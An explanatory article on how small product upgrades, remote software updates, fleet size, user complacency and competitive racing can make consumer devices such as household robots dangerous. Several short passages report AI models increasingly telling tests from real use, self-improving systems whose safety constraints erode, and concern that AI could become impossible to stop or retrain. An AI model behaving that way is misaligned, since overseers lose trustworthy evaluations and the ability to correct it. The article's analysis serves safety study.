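# How small upgrades and commercial racing can make consumer products dangerous before anyone notices

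## What does it mean for a product to become dangerous by small steps?

A consumer product becomes dangerous by small steps when its maker adds one ability after another, each of which looks safe on its own, until the product can hurt people in ways that nobody has checked for. This pattern matters more than it used to because products now change after sale. A toaster sold in 1990 did the same job in 2000, so the original judgment that it was safe still applied. Cars, speakers, toys and household robots now receive new software over a network after people have started using them. Many also rely on artificial intelligence (AI), software that learns its behaviour from data, which the maker can also replace remotely.

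Writers on environmental decline use the term "creeping normality" for a related pattern, in which people accept a large change because it happens in steps too small to object to. With products, even the experts whose job is to object, in a maker's test laboratory or at a regulator, often see the change in the same small steps.

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy states, estimates in *The scale of the consumer product safety problem* (2026) that unsafe products of all kinds cause close to 30,000 deaths and over 5 million injuries a year in its member countries. The estimate does not count harms from software or AI separately. In the UK, the Office for Product Safety and Standards (OPSS), which regulates consumer goods, keeps a database of unsafe products. The most common harms in its *Product Safety Database report 2024 to 2025* were fire (23% of the notifications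 that named a harm), injuries (19%) and electric shock (15%). A computer can cause any of these harms, but they also occur in products without one.

### The basic terms

A **hazard** is a possible source of harm, such as a moving arm, a hot battery or an open network connection. The IEC, the international body for electrical standards, lists electric shock, crushing, cutting, fire and drowning as examples.

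**Risk** combines how likely a hazard is to cause harm with how severe that harm would be. A bread knife is the same hazard in a locked drawer as on a low table beside a toddler, but the risk is much higher on the table. Committees that write safety standards work from ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), which splits the likelihood into exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the chance of avoiding or limiting the harm. An upgrade can change any of these without adding a new hazard. If a robot runs only while its owner watches, the owner can grab it. Once the owner can start it by phone from the office, it may run while a babysitter is at home who doesn't know where the off switch is.

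In the same guide, ISO/IEC use "safe" to mean protected from recognised hazards that are likely to cause harm, not from all hazards, as people commonly assume. A product can therefore count as safe and still contain an **unrecognised hazard**, one that exists in a product in use but that neither its maker nor a regulator has identified and assessed. *Update on OPSS Artificial Intelligence (AI) Research* (2024), a study that OPSS commissioned from the Centre for Strategy & Evaluation Services (CSES), gives the example of a cleaning robot that developers train in rooms without open stairs and a customer then switches on in a house that has them. Stairs are a familiar hazard, but the developers missed it because the training rooms had none.

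A **capability upgrade** is any change that lets a product do more. Adding a timer that boils a kettle at six in the morning is a capability upgrade, but fitting a firmer handle is not. The timer also lets water boil with nobody in the room.

The **baseline** is the older version that someone compares the new kettle with to judge whether it is safe. The new kettle may differ from last year's model only in its timer, but from the plain kettle of ten years ago in eight ways. A maker who always compares with last year's model has a moving baseline. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) warns that when a robot goes through repeated rounds of improvement, a limit on the risk of one round guarantees nothing about the risk over the robot's lifetime, and the same is true of the kettle.

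A **fleet** is all the units of a product in use at one time. Under the definitions in OPSS's *Risk Lexicon* (2021), the level of a hazard depends partly on how many people it could affect, so the size of the fleet matters. A large fleet can also expose defects that testing misses. Suppose a battery defect starts a fire in one unit in a million each year. A maker who runs 500 units in a laboratory for a year has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of seeing a fire. With two million units in people's homes, the same defect causes about two fires a year.

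**Racing dynamics** are pressure to release sooner, or to take fewer precautions, because a rival may get ahead. Two toy makers competing for Christmas sales feel this pressure in October, when another month of testing would make them miss the season. *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes Tesla, Figure and 1X as racing to bring humanoid robots into homes. The article has no evidence on whether this rivalry leads any of the three companies to test less.

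### Four ways to gain capability

The oldest way to upgrade a product is to release a new hardware version. The appliance maker Miele, for example, puts cameras in large ovens, and software uses the images of the food to suggest a cooking mode. Only people who buy the new model get the new ability, which keeps the change visible and fairly slow. Hardware changes are also hard to undo. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of a robot whose gripper has been replaced. Behaviour that worked with the old gripper may fail with the new one, and going back to earlier software does not restore it.

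A remote update is a software change sent over a network to products already in use. It can reach a whole fleet overnight, which is very useful when it repairs a fault. But it also means that the product in someone's home is no longer the same as the one that was tested. CSES warn that products that were safe when they went on sale could cause harm after a software update.

Some products do much of their processing on the maker's servers, so the maker can upgrade them without changing the device itself. A smart speaker, for example, sends its owner's words to those servers, where an AI model interprets them, and a new model there upgrades every speaker at once. CSES describe such a change to Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa. Amazon announced in 2023 that a new large language model (an AI model trained on large amounts of text) would power the assistant, after which one spoken sentence could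 start a task involving several devices.

The remaining way is a connection to other devices, which may create an ability that neither product has alone. If someone plugs an old fan heater into a smart plug and leaves the heater's switch on, it can be started from a phone while the bedroom is empty. The heater's maker changed nothing, and the plug's maker may never have thought about heaters. LG has built a household robot that acts as a similar hub, controlling other connected devices in the home.

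Any of these changes can invalidate earlier evidence that a product is safe. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), a paper on how developers document that a system is safe enough to use, lists model updates, retraining, new data and links to new tools among the changes that may alter the risk and make the old evidence outdated.

### An invented robot and its five upgrades

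A company might sell a floor-cleaning robot, a disc 35 centimetres across that rolls around a room, sweeps, and turns away when it bumps into something. People might trip over it, its brush might catch a child's hair, and its battery might overheat. The company assesses these risks before the first sale and finds them tolerable.

The next model has a camera, which lets it tell a table leg from a sock and steer around both. It also stores pictures of the inside of the home. The change looks minor because phones and doorbells already have cameras, and because the robot now bumps into fewer things, which if anything improves its safety record.

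A year later the maker adds an internet link, so owners can start the robot from work and the maker can send it updates. Televisions have had such links for years, and being able to repair faults after sale is an advantage. But someone outside the house can now set the robot moving, and its pictures can be sent out of the house.

The next upgrade is an arm that picks up socks and toys before the brush reaches them. It is short and slow, and it lifts half a kilogram. An engineer who compares it with a factory robot, or even a garage door, will find very little force to worry about. But the robot can now reach above the floor and move objects from where people left them.

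The next upgrade, spoken commands, requires no new parts. The version with an arm already has a microphone, which the maker added to detect a jammed brush. A remote update lets the robot use it to pick up speech, and an AI model on the maker's servers turns sentences into movements. Few owners give this much thought, because smart speakers have made talking to machines ordinary. But the robot, which used to have four buttons, now accepts any request that can be put into words, and the request could come from a visitor or a five-year-old.

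The last upgrade lets other companies' apps control the robot. For example, a home-automation app can send it to the kitchen when the oven timer rings. Apps can give only the commands that the owner could already give by voice, but those commands now come from software the maker did not write, at times nobody in the house chose.

The product began as a sweeper. It can now see a home, pick things up, and act on instructions from strangers and other machines, though nobody at the company ever proposed building a product that could do all of this.

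### Three claims that need different evidence

People who worry about upgrades like these may be making any of three claims, and arguments go wrong when people use evidence for one claim to support another.

The most modest claim, the injury claim, is that upgrades can cause injuries that no single review foresaw. For example, someone tells the robot to clear the coffee table, and the arm drags down a cloth with a pot of tea on it. The arm's reviewers had pictured it picking up socks from the floor, and the speech feature's reviewers had checked whether the robot understood the words.

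The fleet claim is that upgrades can create dangers across a whole fleet. Because the robots share software, one faulty update or one intruder on the maker's servers could set them all moving on the same night, whereas worn brushes fail in one house at a time. The claim therefore needs evidence about failures with a common cause as well as about single accidents.

The strongest claim, the control claim, is that a series of upgrades can lead to AI systems that people can no longer correct, meaning reliably stop, retrain or replace. This is unlikely to start with a floor robot. The claim concerns the general-purpose AI models that companies build into such products and connect to more and more equipment. Someone can consistently accept the injury claim and reject this one.

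### The evidence so far

The OPSS study's findings on the injury claim are mostly reassuring. CSES did the research between May and September 2024, using only documents and excluding vehicles, and OPSS published it in July 2025. The study draws on a 2023 survey by techUK, a trade association, which found that 80% of UK adults owned at least one connected home device. That figure is a poor measure of AI use, because market figures count AI products together with products that are only connected, such as smart plugs. Smart speakers are a better guide because they do depend on AI. 45% of adults had one, up from 29% in 2020. Far fewer had smart washing machines (8%) or smart refrigerators (4%).

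CSES found "limited evidence of concrete harms". It searched an OECD monitor that collects news reports of AI incidents and of events that could have led to one. Of the monitor's 11,536 entries worldwide, 167, or about 1.4%, came under consumer products. Only four of those concerned the UK between December 2017 and June 2024, and none involved a household item. They included stories about AI images of the ideal British man and woman, face-recognition cameras in shops, and software that bought up toys for resale. *AI's Evolving Role in Product Safety* (2025), a summary by the regulator OPSS, reports growing evidence of non-physical harm, such as privacy violations, and limited evidence of physical harm, which it considers possible in theory.

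This is some reassurance, because if AI appliances had been injuring large numbers of people by 2024, newspapers would probably have reported a few of the cases. But the monitor then took no reports from consumers, courts or regulators, and CSES accept that the true number of harms could be higher, or lower once the safety benefits of AI are counted too. They also repeat three explanations that their 2021 study offered for why so few harms were recorded. Makers may be taking care. The products may be too new and too rare to have hurt many people yet, in which case the reassurance is temporary. Or investigators may struggle to work out what part the AI played, in which case some of the harm is already in the statistics but attributed to other causes. The study cannot distinguish between these explanations, and it was not designed to test whether small upgrades add up to a danger.

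In March 2026 the OECD reported that software flaws had made connected e-scooters brake abruptly and that connectivity failures had made smart ovens turn on unexpectedly. These examples show that software and network faults can create physical hazards. However, the OECD gave no figures and did not say whether an upgrade had introduced the faults, so the examples do not prove that small changes had built up into a danger.

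A recent case illustrates the fleet claim fairly clearly, because one weakness exposed thousands of homes at once. In February 2026, according to Lichtenberg, a software engineer named Sammy Azdoufal wanted to steer his new DJI Romo robot vacuum with a game controller and found that DJI's servers gave him owner's access to nearly 7,000 of the machines in 24 countries. He could reach live camera pictures, microphones and floor plans from strangers' homes. He reported the flaw instead of exploiting it, and DJI issued a fix. OECD's *Security Flaw in DJI ROMO Robot Vacuums Exposes Thousands to Privacy Breach* (2026), an entry in the same monitor that CSES had searched, classes the event as an actual incident because of the harm to privacy. The entry is AI-generated and does not represent the organisation's official view. Nobody was physically hurt, and the vacuums had no arms, so the step from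 exposed pictures to physical danger across a fleet is still an inference, though not a very large one.

Much of the evidence for the control claim is argument. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with over 100 contributing experts, distinguishes risks that have already produced documented harm from risks that are uncertain but could be severe. According to Computer Weekly, the review concludes that AI systems could not yet cause loss of control, and that there is too little evidence to say when or how that might change. That judgement dates from February 2026, which is a long time ago in this field. Bengio and colleagues also report that testing before release has become harder because AI models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a clean test result is weaker evidence of safety than it was. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and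 the roboticist Rodney Brooks disagree about whether gradual release would still give people enough warning.

*Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) describes how small updates could make an AI system dangerous when the system takes part in its own improvement. In what it calls safety-property erosion, successive updates weaken a constraint that used to be reliable, even as the system gets better at its tasks. Someone who looks only at performance would see steady progress. To find the damage, an evaluator has to go back through the intermediate versions, which is possible only if the developer has kept them.

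## How can upgrades that each pass a safety check add up to a hazard?

The cleaning robot can become dangerous even if its maker checks every upgrade before release and finds no problem. Increases in risk that are each too small to measure can compound, and two harmless functions can combine badly. Added speed or a longer arm can take the robot past the point where it starts to injure people. A fault too rare to show up in the laboratory can occur daily in a large fleet, and owners can stop watching the robot. The robot figures below are invented, but the arithmetic applies to any product.

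### Comparing each version with the last

Suppose ten upgrades to a robot each raise the chance of injury by 10%. Together they multiply the risk by 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6. An engineer who compares the tenth version only with the ninth finds a 10% rise and misses the 160% rise since the original robot.

The small rise is also far harder to detect. Injuries vary by chance from month to month, and for rare, independent events the typical variation (the standard deviation) is the square root of the expected number. Say the maker knows the old injury rate and would expect E injuries over some period if nothing had changed. It wants an alarm that goes off falsely at most 5% of the time, and that goes off 80% of the time if the rate has risen by 10%. To meet the first condition, the alarm level must lie 1.645 standard deviations above E. To meet the second, it must lie 0.842 standard deviations below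 the new expected number, 1.1E. Both hold when

E + 1.645√E = 1.1E − 0.842√(1.1E)

which simplifies to 0.1E = 2.53√E. So √E is about 25.3, and E is about 640 injuries.

For the 2.6-fold rise, the same formula gives an E of 3.5, but the approximation is poor for such small numbers, and exact probabilities give about five. When the maker expects five injuries, the chance of ten or more is 3% if that expectation is correct and 83% if the true expectation is 13.

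If the original fleet caused 64 minor injuries a year, the maker would need ten years of data to detect a 10% rise from one update. A maker that sends out an update every month therefore never has enough data to judge any one of them. After ten updates that each raised injuries by 10%, about a month of data would be enough to detect the combined rise, provided that somebody compared that month's injuries with the original rate.

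Statisticians call a similar problem in drug trials "bio-creep". If each new drug only has to be not much worse than the last approved one, the approved drugs can get steadily worse. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated this for software that diagnoses disease. They scored it on sensitivity, the share of ill people it flags, and specificity, the share of healthy people it clears. The simulated developer kept proposing updates that gained 1.25 percentage points on one score and lost 2.5 on the other, within the permitted loss of five points. When each update had to pass a comparison with only the last approved version, about nine were approved, sensitivity fell from 0.788 to 0.715, and specificity fell by nearly as much. When each update had to pass a comparison with every earlier approved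 version, sensitivity ended at 0.778.

Feng and colleagues designed that simulation to produce a decline. In another simulation, the proposed updates improved at first, then alternated between getting worse and getting better. Comparing each update with the last version worked well there, and both scores ended at about 0.80. Comparing updates only with the original did worse, at 0.75, because the original was so poor that even bad updates could beat it.

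A moving baseline is therefore most dangerous when the changes tend to raise the risk, as when a maker keeps replacing parts with cheaper ones. If five of the robot's ten upgrades raised the risk by 10% and the other five lowered it by 10%, the final risk would be about 5% below where it started.

### Functions that are safe alone

The robot uses a camera to steer around furniture, and the maker has tested the camera in lit rooms. The maker has also tested that commands from other companies' apps arrive correctly. Then a home-automation app switches off the lights at midnight to save electricity and starts the robot, which drives through a dark hall where a dog is sleeping. This is an interaction hazard, meaning that it arises from two or more functions together and would not show up in tests of each function alone.

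The number of combinations to check for such hazards grows faster than the number of functions. A product with n functions has n(n − 1)/2 pairs of them. The robot's five added functions (camera, internet link, arm, speech and apps) form 10 pairs, and ten functions would form 45. If each pair takes a week to test, five functions take 10 weeks and ten functions take 45. Some hazards require three or more functions at once. Ten functions form 1,013 combinations of two or more, which would take over 19 years to test at a week each.

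Most of these combinations are harmless, and engineers can rule out many of them by design. If the arm locks whenever the wheels turn, nobody has to test the robot driving with its arm swinging. But the tenth function adds nine new pairs, and reviewers who check only whether the new function works will miss all nine.

### Small steps across a threshold

Suppose the maker then builds a larger, 30 kg robot that carries laundry between rooms. The first version moves at 0.5 metres per second, slower than a stroll, and each new version is 0.1 metres per second faster. After ten upgrades, the robot moves at 1.5 metres per second, the speed of a brisk walk.

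The energy of a moving object is half its mass times the square of its speed, so tripling the speed multiplies the energy by nine. The energy is 3.75 joules at the original speed (½ × 30 × 0.5²) and 33.75 joules at the final speed. A one-kilogram bag of sugar lands with the lower energy after falling 38 centimetres and with the higher energy after falling 3.4 metres, as from an upstairs window.

Equal steps in speed add different amounts of energy. The first step adds 1.65 joules and the last adds 4.35, so an engineer who approves the last step because it is "another 0.1" is adding more than two and a half times as much energy as the first did.

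Suppose that a knock from this robot starts to break an older person's bones at 20 joules. The seventh upgrade raises the robot's speed from 1.1 to 1.2 metres per second and its energy from 18.15 to 21.6 joules, which is above that threshold. The upgrade looks safe because the previous six were the same size and caused nothing worse than bruises. Real bodies have no single threshold, because the injury also depends on where the robot hits, how sharp its edge is and whether the person is standing against a wall.

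Other quantities have thresholds too. If a kitchen worktop is 90 centimetres high, an arm that reaches 85 centimetres cannot touch a knife lying on it, but an arm that reaches 95 can. These thresholds are probably the easiest part of the problem to manage, because engineers can often calculate them in advance. But the maker has to limit the total speed or reach, since a limit on the size of each increase would allow all ten upgrades.

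### Rare faults in a large fleet

Before release, the maker runs its test robots for 3,000 hours, and nobody gets hurt. The statistical "rule of three" estimates how dangerous the robot could still be: if no harmful event occurs in n trials, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to remember this rule when they read of an operation with no complications so far. The rule comes from a 1983 paper, which they cite as "If nothing goes wrong is everything alright?"

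For the robot, 3/3,000 is one harmful event per 1,000 hours. If that were the true rate, the chance of getting through 3,000 hours without an event would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%, which is just high enough that the maker cannot rule the rate out. If 100,000 robots in homes each ran two hours a day, they would run 200,000 hours a day in total, and that rate would mean 200 harmful events a day.

The maker would need 600,000 test hours without an event to rule out more than one event a day in that fleet. Testing 100 robots day and night would take 250 days to reach that total, while the fleet reaches it in three days of normal use.

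The 200 harmful events a day is an upper limit, and the true number could be far lower. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* criticises the rule of three as pessimistic, and warns that the pessimism compounds when someone combines several such limits. A maker who added up the limits for ten separately tested functions would probably overstate the danger considerably. But even if the true rate were a hundred times lower than the limit, the fleet would cause two harmful events a day, and 3,000 hours of testing would almost certainly have shown none.

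A maker that updates a product often may never test any one version for many hours. An upgrade can also cause more injuries by increasing use. If spoken commands lead people to run a robot for four hours a day instead of two, injuries double even though the risk per hour is unchanged.

### Owners who stop watching

A robot that makes fewer dangerous moves can still do more harm if its owner watches it less closely. Suppose the robot makes a dangerous move once in every 100 tasks, and the owner, standing nearby, stops nine out of ten of them. In 10,000 tasks it makes 100 dangerous moves, and ten get through. An upgrade then halves the dangerous moves to 50, but the owner starts reading in the next room and stops only half of them, so 25 get through. If the upgrade had cut the dangerous moves to ten, the owner could have left the house and still no more than ten would have got through.

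Psychologists call the failure to watch a machine closely enough "automation-induced complacency". Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, tested for it in 24 adults using a flight simulation. They steered and managed fuel by hand while a computer monitored four gauges, on which 16 malfunctions appeared every ten minutes. The researchers warned the participants that the computer would miss some malfunctions and asked them to catch those. For one group, the computer caught the same number in every ten-minute period, either 14 or 9 of the 16. For the other group, it alternated between 14 and 9.

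The two groups began at a similar level, but from the second ten-minute block onwards the group with the steady computer caught significantly fewer of the computer's misses. The group with the changeable computer was catching over 80% after the fourth block, while the steady group's rate stayed low. The researchers turned off the computer's monitoring for the last 20 minutes, and the steady group improved but never caught up with the other group.

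In this experiment, how closely people watched the computer depended on whether its behaviour stayed the same. Within the steady group, it made no significant difference whether the computer caught 14 malfunctions or 9, so the experiment does not quite show that people watch less as a machine fails less. But even the better computer missed one malfunction in eight, and few people would keep a household robot that unreliable.

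In *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity*, Bailey (2004) tested automation with more realistic reliability and found that it severely impaired people's monitoring, which worsened as they gained experience with the system. People who trusted the system more also monitored it less well. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes an earlier experiment in which people caught more failures when the automation was less reliable, though still fewer than when they did the job by hand.

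People seem much more likely to miss an automated system's failures when they have something else to do. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, found that people caught failures very efficiently when watching the gauges was their only task. This offers little reassurance about household robots, because people buy them in order to do something else, and drivers of partly automated cars are tempted to do the same.

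An experiment with AI agents found that people can also be confident while missing faults. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six small programming jobs each, with an AI agent writing the code. In two of the six jobs, the code contained a fault that the automatic checks did not reveal. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 such faults. In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the finished code at four or five out of five.

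Some jobs contained an obvious failure instead. When a hidden fault came in the next job, participants caught 12 of 24. When one job with correct code came in between, they caught 1 of 11. This is only weak evidence that a single success is enough to make people relax, because the two figures come from just 12 and 6 people. Over the whole experiment, participants did about equally well before and after seeing an obvious failure (39% and 40%).

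However, users do not simply stop supervising. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports usage data from the AI company Anthropic on its programming agent, Claude Code. New users let it act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions do so in over 40%. But the experienced users also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of work steps, compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change of method, from approving everything in advance to stepping in when something goes wrong. This may be a sensible way to supervise software, because programmers can often undo a mistake, but it works less well for a robot arm handling a pot of tea, because a spill can't be undone.

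### How an organisation gets used to a warning

A competent maker may miss the build-up even though its engineers can do all of these calculations. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied a similar failure at NASA, the US space agency, which lost the space shuttle Challenger and its crew of seven on 28 January 1986.

The shuttle's booster rockets came in segments, and rubber O-rings sealed the joints between them against hot gas. The original design allowed no damage to the rings, but on the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, the gas burned away about 1.3 millimetres of one. Engineers judged this acceptable because rings with deeper damage had still sealed in tests. More damage followed on later flights. On one in January 1985, the gas burned a ring a third as deep as the cut that had made a ring fail in a test, and NASA called this a safety factor of three. Richard Feynman, a physicist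 on the commission that investigated the Challenger accident, objected that a part has no safety factor when it is suffering damage that its design does not allow.

The evidence that cold made the problem worse was already in the records. Of the 23 earlier flights whose boosters NASA had recovered, seven had damaged rings in the joints between segments. These seven included all four flights with joints colder than 18 °C, but only three of the 19 warmer ones. On the evening before the launch, with the joints likely to be near freezing, engineers at the boosters' manufacturer argued for a delay. But the discussion focused on the flights with damage, some of which had been warm. Without the undamaged flights for comparison, the effect of cold was hard to see. The managers went ahead with the launch, a joint failed, and the shuttle broke apart after 73 seconds.

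Vaughan called this process the "normalization of deviance". People depart from a standard, nothing terrible happens, and the departure becomes the new standard. She found that the people involved had mostly followed their organisation's procedures, so stricter enforcement might not have saved the crew. Similarly, the robot's engineers might see in the logs that the arm sometimes closes gently on a finger. Nobody complains, so they record it as acceptable. When a stronger arm arrives two years later, its reviewers find finger contact already listed as acceptable.

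The engineers who asked for a delay complicate this account, because the danger had not become normal to them. Part of the failure that night was that managers overruled them.

### Drift under cost pressure

Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, offers a more general explanation that does not depend on anyone seeing a warning. He pictures an organisation's everyday work as moving within a space that has three boundaries: bankruptcy, staff overload and accidents. Managers push the work away from bankruptcy by cutting costs, and staff push it away from overload by finding easier ways to do things. Both pressures tend to move it towards the accident boundary, which is usually the hardest of the three to see.

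Back-up protections can hide this movement. Suppose the robot has a bumper that stops the wheels on contact and a camera that stops them before contact, and each fails independently once in every 1,000 dangerous moments. Both fail together once in a million. If a team removes the bumper to save money, the failure rate rises to one in 1,000, but a test with 500 dangerous moments would still have a 61% chance of showing no failure. Meanwhile, a second team may raise the robot's speed because it believes the bumper is still there. Rasmussen points out that how far one person can safely go depends on which protections others have already weakened.

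Rasmussen's main example is the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise, which capsized off Zeebrugge, Belgium, in 1987 after leaving port with its bow doors open, killing 193 people. He traces the accident to decisions made in different places at different times. A shipyard had added equipment that made the ship heavier, trucks routinely carried excess loads, and the company sometimes took too many passengers. The company had also moved the ship to a port with a different kind of berth, which changed the docking procedure, and it pressed crews to save time. Each decision made sense to the people who made it, but none of them could see the whole combination.

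Rasmussen doubts that extra safety margins solve the problem, because people tend to use them up. He also thinks safety campaigns work only while somebody keeps pushing them. He would rather identify the boundary explicitly and make it visible to the people working near it. For the laundry robot, that could mean putting the energy limit in joules on the form every team must complete to change the robot's speed or weight.

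### Are such accidents inevitable?

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will have serious accidents however well people run them. These systems are complex, meaning that their parts can affect one another in ways nobody expects, and tightly coupled, meaning that one failure leads to the next too quickly for anyone to step in. His starting point was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open while a light on the control panel suggested that it had closed. The operators misread the state of the reactor and cut back the emergency cooling water.

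Some upgrades make the robot more like the complex, tightly coupled systems Perrow feared. Apps from other companies add complexity. Remote updates couple the robots tightly, since a fault can reach every home before anyone has looked at the first report. Perrow also warned that safety devices can add to the problem. A safety sensor fitted to a robot with ten functions creates ten new pairs to check, one with each function. However, Perrow was writing about systems that could cause a catastrophe. A single floor robot could not, although a whole fleet controlled from the same servers comes closer.

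Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts at the University of California, Berkeley, replied by studying organisations that should have had more disasters if Perrow was right: US nuclear aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a Californian nuclear power station. They called these "high-reliability organisations". Researchers in this tradition found that staff there report small errors promptly and treat them as signs of a wider problem. They also found that in an emergency, the person who knows most decides, whatever their rank.

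Both sides accept that complexity and tight coupling can cause accidents, but they disagree about whether good management can prevent them. A clean record cannot easily settle this. Roberts suggested that an organisation counts as highly reliable if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times and did not. By the rule of three, 30,000 chances to fail without a failure are still consistent with a true failure rate as high as one in 10,000.

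A robot maker could copy some of these habits, especially reporting small errors promptly. But an aircraft carrier has a trained crew that practises constantly, while a home robot's operator may be five years old. A navy can also spend another month on training without losing customers.

### Is the drift visible only afterwards?

Critics of these theories can reply that any organisation that has had an accident looks in hindsight as if it was drifting. Investigators know which of the many small decisions to look for, and they rarely examine companies that made similar decisions and had no accident. Psychologists have also shown that people who know an outcome judge it to have been more predictable than people who don't know it.

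Rasmussen himself supplies some of the evidence for this objection. He observes that workers almost never follow rules to the letter, even in nuclear power stations, so after an accident it is always easy to find somebody who broke one. He concludes that investigators should pay less attention to individual errors and more to the pressures on everybody. But companies that never have an accident also face cost pressure, so finding it after an accident is only weak evidence that it was a cause.

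One response is to run the theory as a computer simulation, as *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* does. The simulated organisation is under pressure to improve its performance, and it drifts towards the safety boundary. This shows that the explanation is coherent, but not how often real companies behave that way. The calculations about the robot are less open to doubt, because an engineer can do them before anyone gets hurt.

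A company can also test itself for drift before an accident happens. It can write down a limit it would refuse to exceed, such as ten finger contacts per million hours of use, and check two years later whether it has changed that limit. A change does not prove drift, since engineers sometimes learn that the first limit was too strict, but it is a possible sign. At NASA, this sign appeared in 1981, more than four years before the accident.

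## Does competition lead makers to release upgrades too early?

A maker could catch many accumulated hazards by testing for longer and by comparing each version with much older ones. Both take time, so competition gives makers a reason to cut them short. It also gives them a reason to be careful, because customers can leave a company whose products hurt people. Which reason is stronger depends largely on how much a maker gains by being first and on who pays when something goes wrong.

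### A race in which precautions cost speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman turned the first of these reasons into a small mathematical model in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Their model describes a race to build the first very powerful AI, but they note that it also fits other technology races where the winner gains a large advantage.

In the model, n teams compete. Each has a capability c, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and µ. Each team then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

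The size of µ sets how much skill matters compared with skipping precautions. A team can gain at most one point by skipping all of them. If µ is 10, the most skilled team usually leads by more than that, so a rival can't overtake it by skipping precautions, but if µ is 0.1, skipping them decides almost every race.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

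Armstrong and colleagues begin with teams that know nobody's capability, not even their own. All the teams are then in the same position, so they choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. One team now considers lowering its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s to it and a rival's win is worth s(1 − e), so the difference is se, and the expected gain is εse/µ. The cost is that the team might have won anyway, with probability 1/n, and its project is now more likely to fail by ε. That makes an expected loss of ε/n. The teams stop adjusting when gain and loss are equal:

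se/µ = 1/n, and so s = µ/(en)

This holds when µ is below en, and the probability of disaster is then 1 − µ/(en). With e = 1 and µ = 1, for example, that probability is 1/2 for two teams and 4/5 for five. When µ is en or more, the teams take full precautions.

The race also leaves the teams themselves worse off. If both teams in the two-team race took full precautions, each would win half the time and expect a payoff of 1/2. In the race they actually run, each still wins half the time, but half of those wins end in disaster, so each expects only 1/4. Neither team can raise its expected payoff by being more careful on its own.

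If each team knows its own capability x but nobody else's, it chooses s = x/k, up to a maximum of 1, where k = en − e + 1. Weak teams take the most risk because they need it most. The probability of disaster is 1 − nµ/((n + 1)k) when µ is below k, and kⁿ/((n + 1)µⁿ) when µ is k or more.

If all teams know each other's capabilities, only the gap Δ between the best team and the second-best matters. The second team could overtake by cutting its safety to just below s − Δ, where s is the leader's safety level, and would then expect a payoff of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it expects s(1 − e). Overtaking gives the second team no advantage as long as s is no more than Δ/e, so the leader chooses a safety level of Δ/e, or full safety if Δ is larger than e. The probability of disaster is 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) when µ is below e. When µ is e or more, the probability is that expression plus (µ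 − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)µⁿ).

These formulas give the following probabilities of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity e | µ | Nobody's capability known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

The third row is surprising because the risk rises from 0 to 1/3 to 5/12 as the teams learn more, with two teams, e = 1 and µ = 2. A team that knows nothing has little reason to take risks, but it has good reason to once it learns that it is weak or that a rival is right behind it. If the teams are less hostile, though, telling everyone everything can be safer than letting each team know only about itself, as the last row shows.

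Adding competitors usually increases the danger in this model, but not always. When teams know only their own capability, e is 0.5 and µ is 6, the risk falls from about 2.1% with two teams to about 0.5% with five. With more teams, the winner is more likely to be a strong one that did not need to skimp on safety.

### How selling appliances differs from the race

A company that makes floor robots is in a much less desperate position. It can lose sales to a rival this Christmas and still sell a better robot next year. If it sells a dangerous one, its reputation suffers, injured customers may sue under liability laws that vary by country, and it may have to pay for a recall. The 2013 model leaves out these consequences, so it probably overstates how much risk an appliance maker would take.

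The model may understate the temptation in one respect, because a disaster in it ruins every team equally. When one maker's battery catches fire, customers may switch to a competitor, so each maker has less reason to care how safe the others are.

The ability to repair products after sale can shorten the time that a hazard stays in people's homes, but it also makes an early release cheaper. Arora, Caulkins and Telang (2006), in *Sell First, Fix Later*, modelled a software company that could either remove bugs before release or patch them afterwards. Because one patch repairs every copy, a company with a larger market has more reason to release early with more bugs. They also found that a monopolist releases later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best for society, since customers also lose something by waiting. Robot makers can now patch their products after sale too, but a patch can't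 undo injuries such as burns.

The biggest difference is that Armstrong and colleagues let each team choose its level of safety and know exactly what it has chosen, whereas real makers have to look for hazards and don't know how many they have missed. To take an invented example, if testing finds a particular hazard at an average rate of once per ten weeks, the chance of missing it after t weeks is exp(−t/10). Cutting the test from 20 weeks to eight therefore more than triples the chance of missing the hazard, from 14% to 45%.

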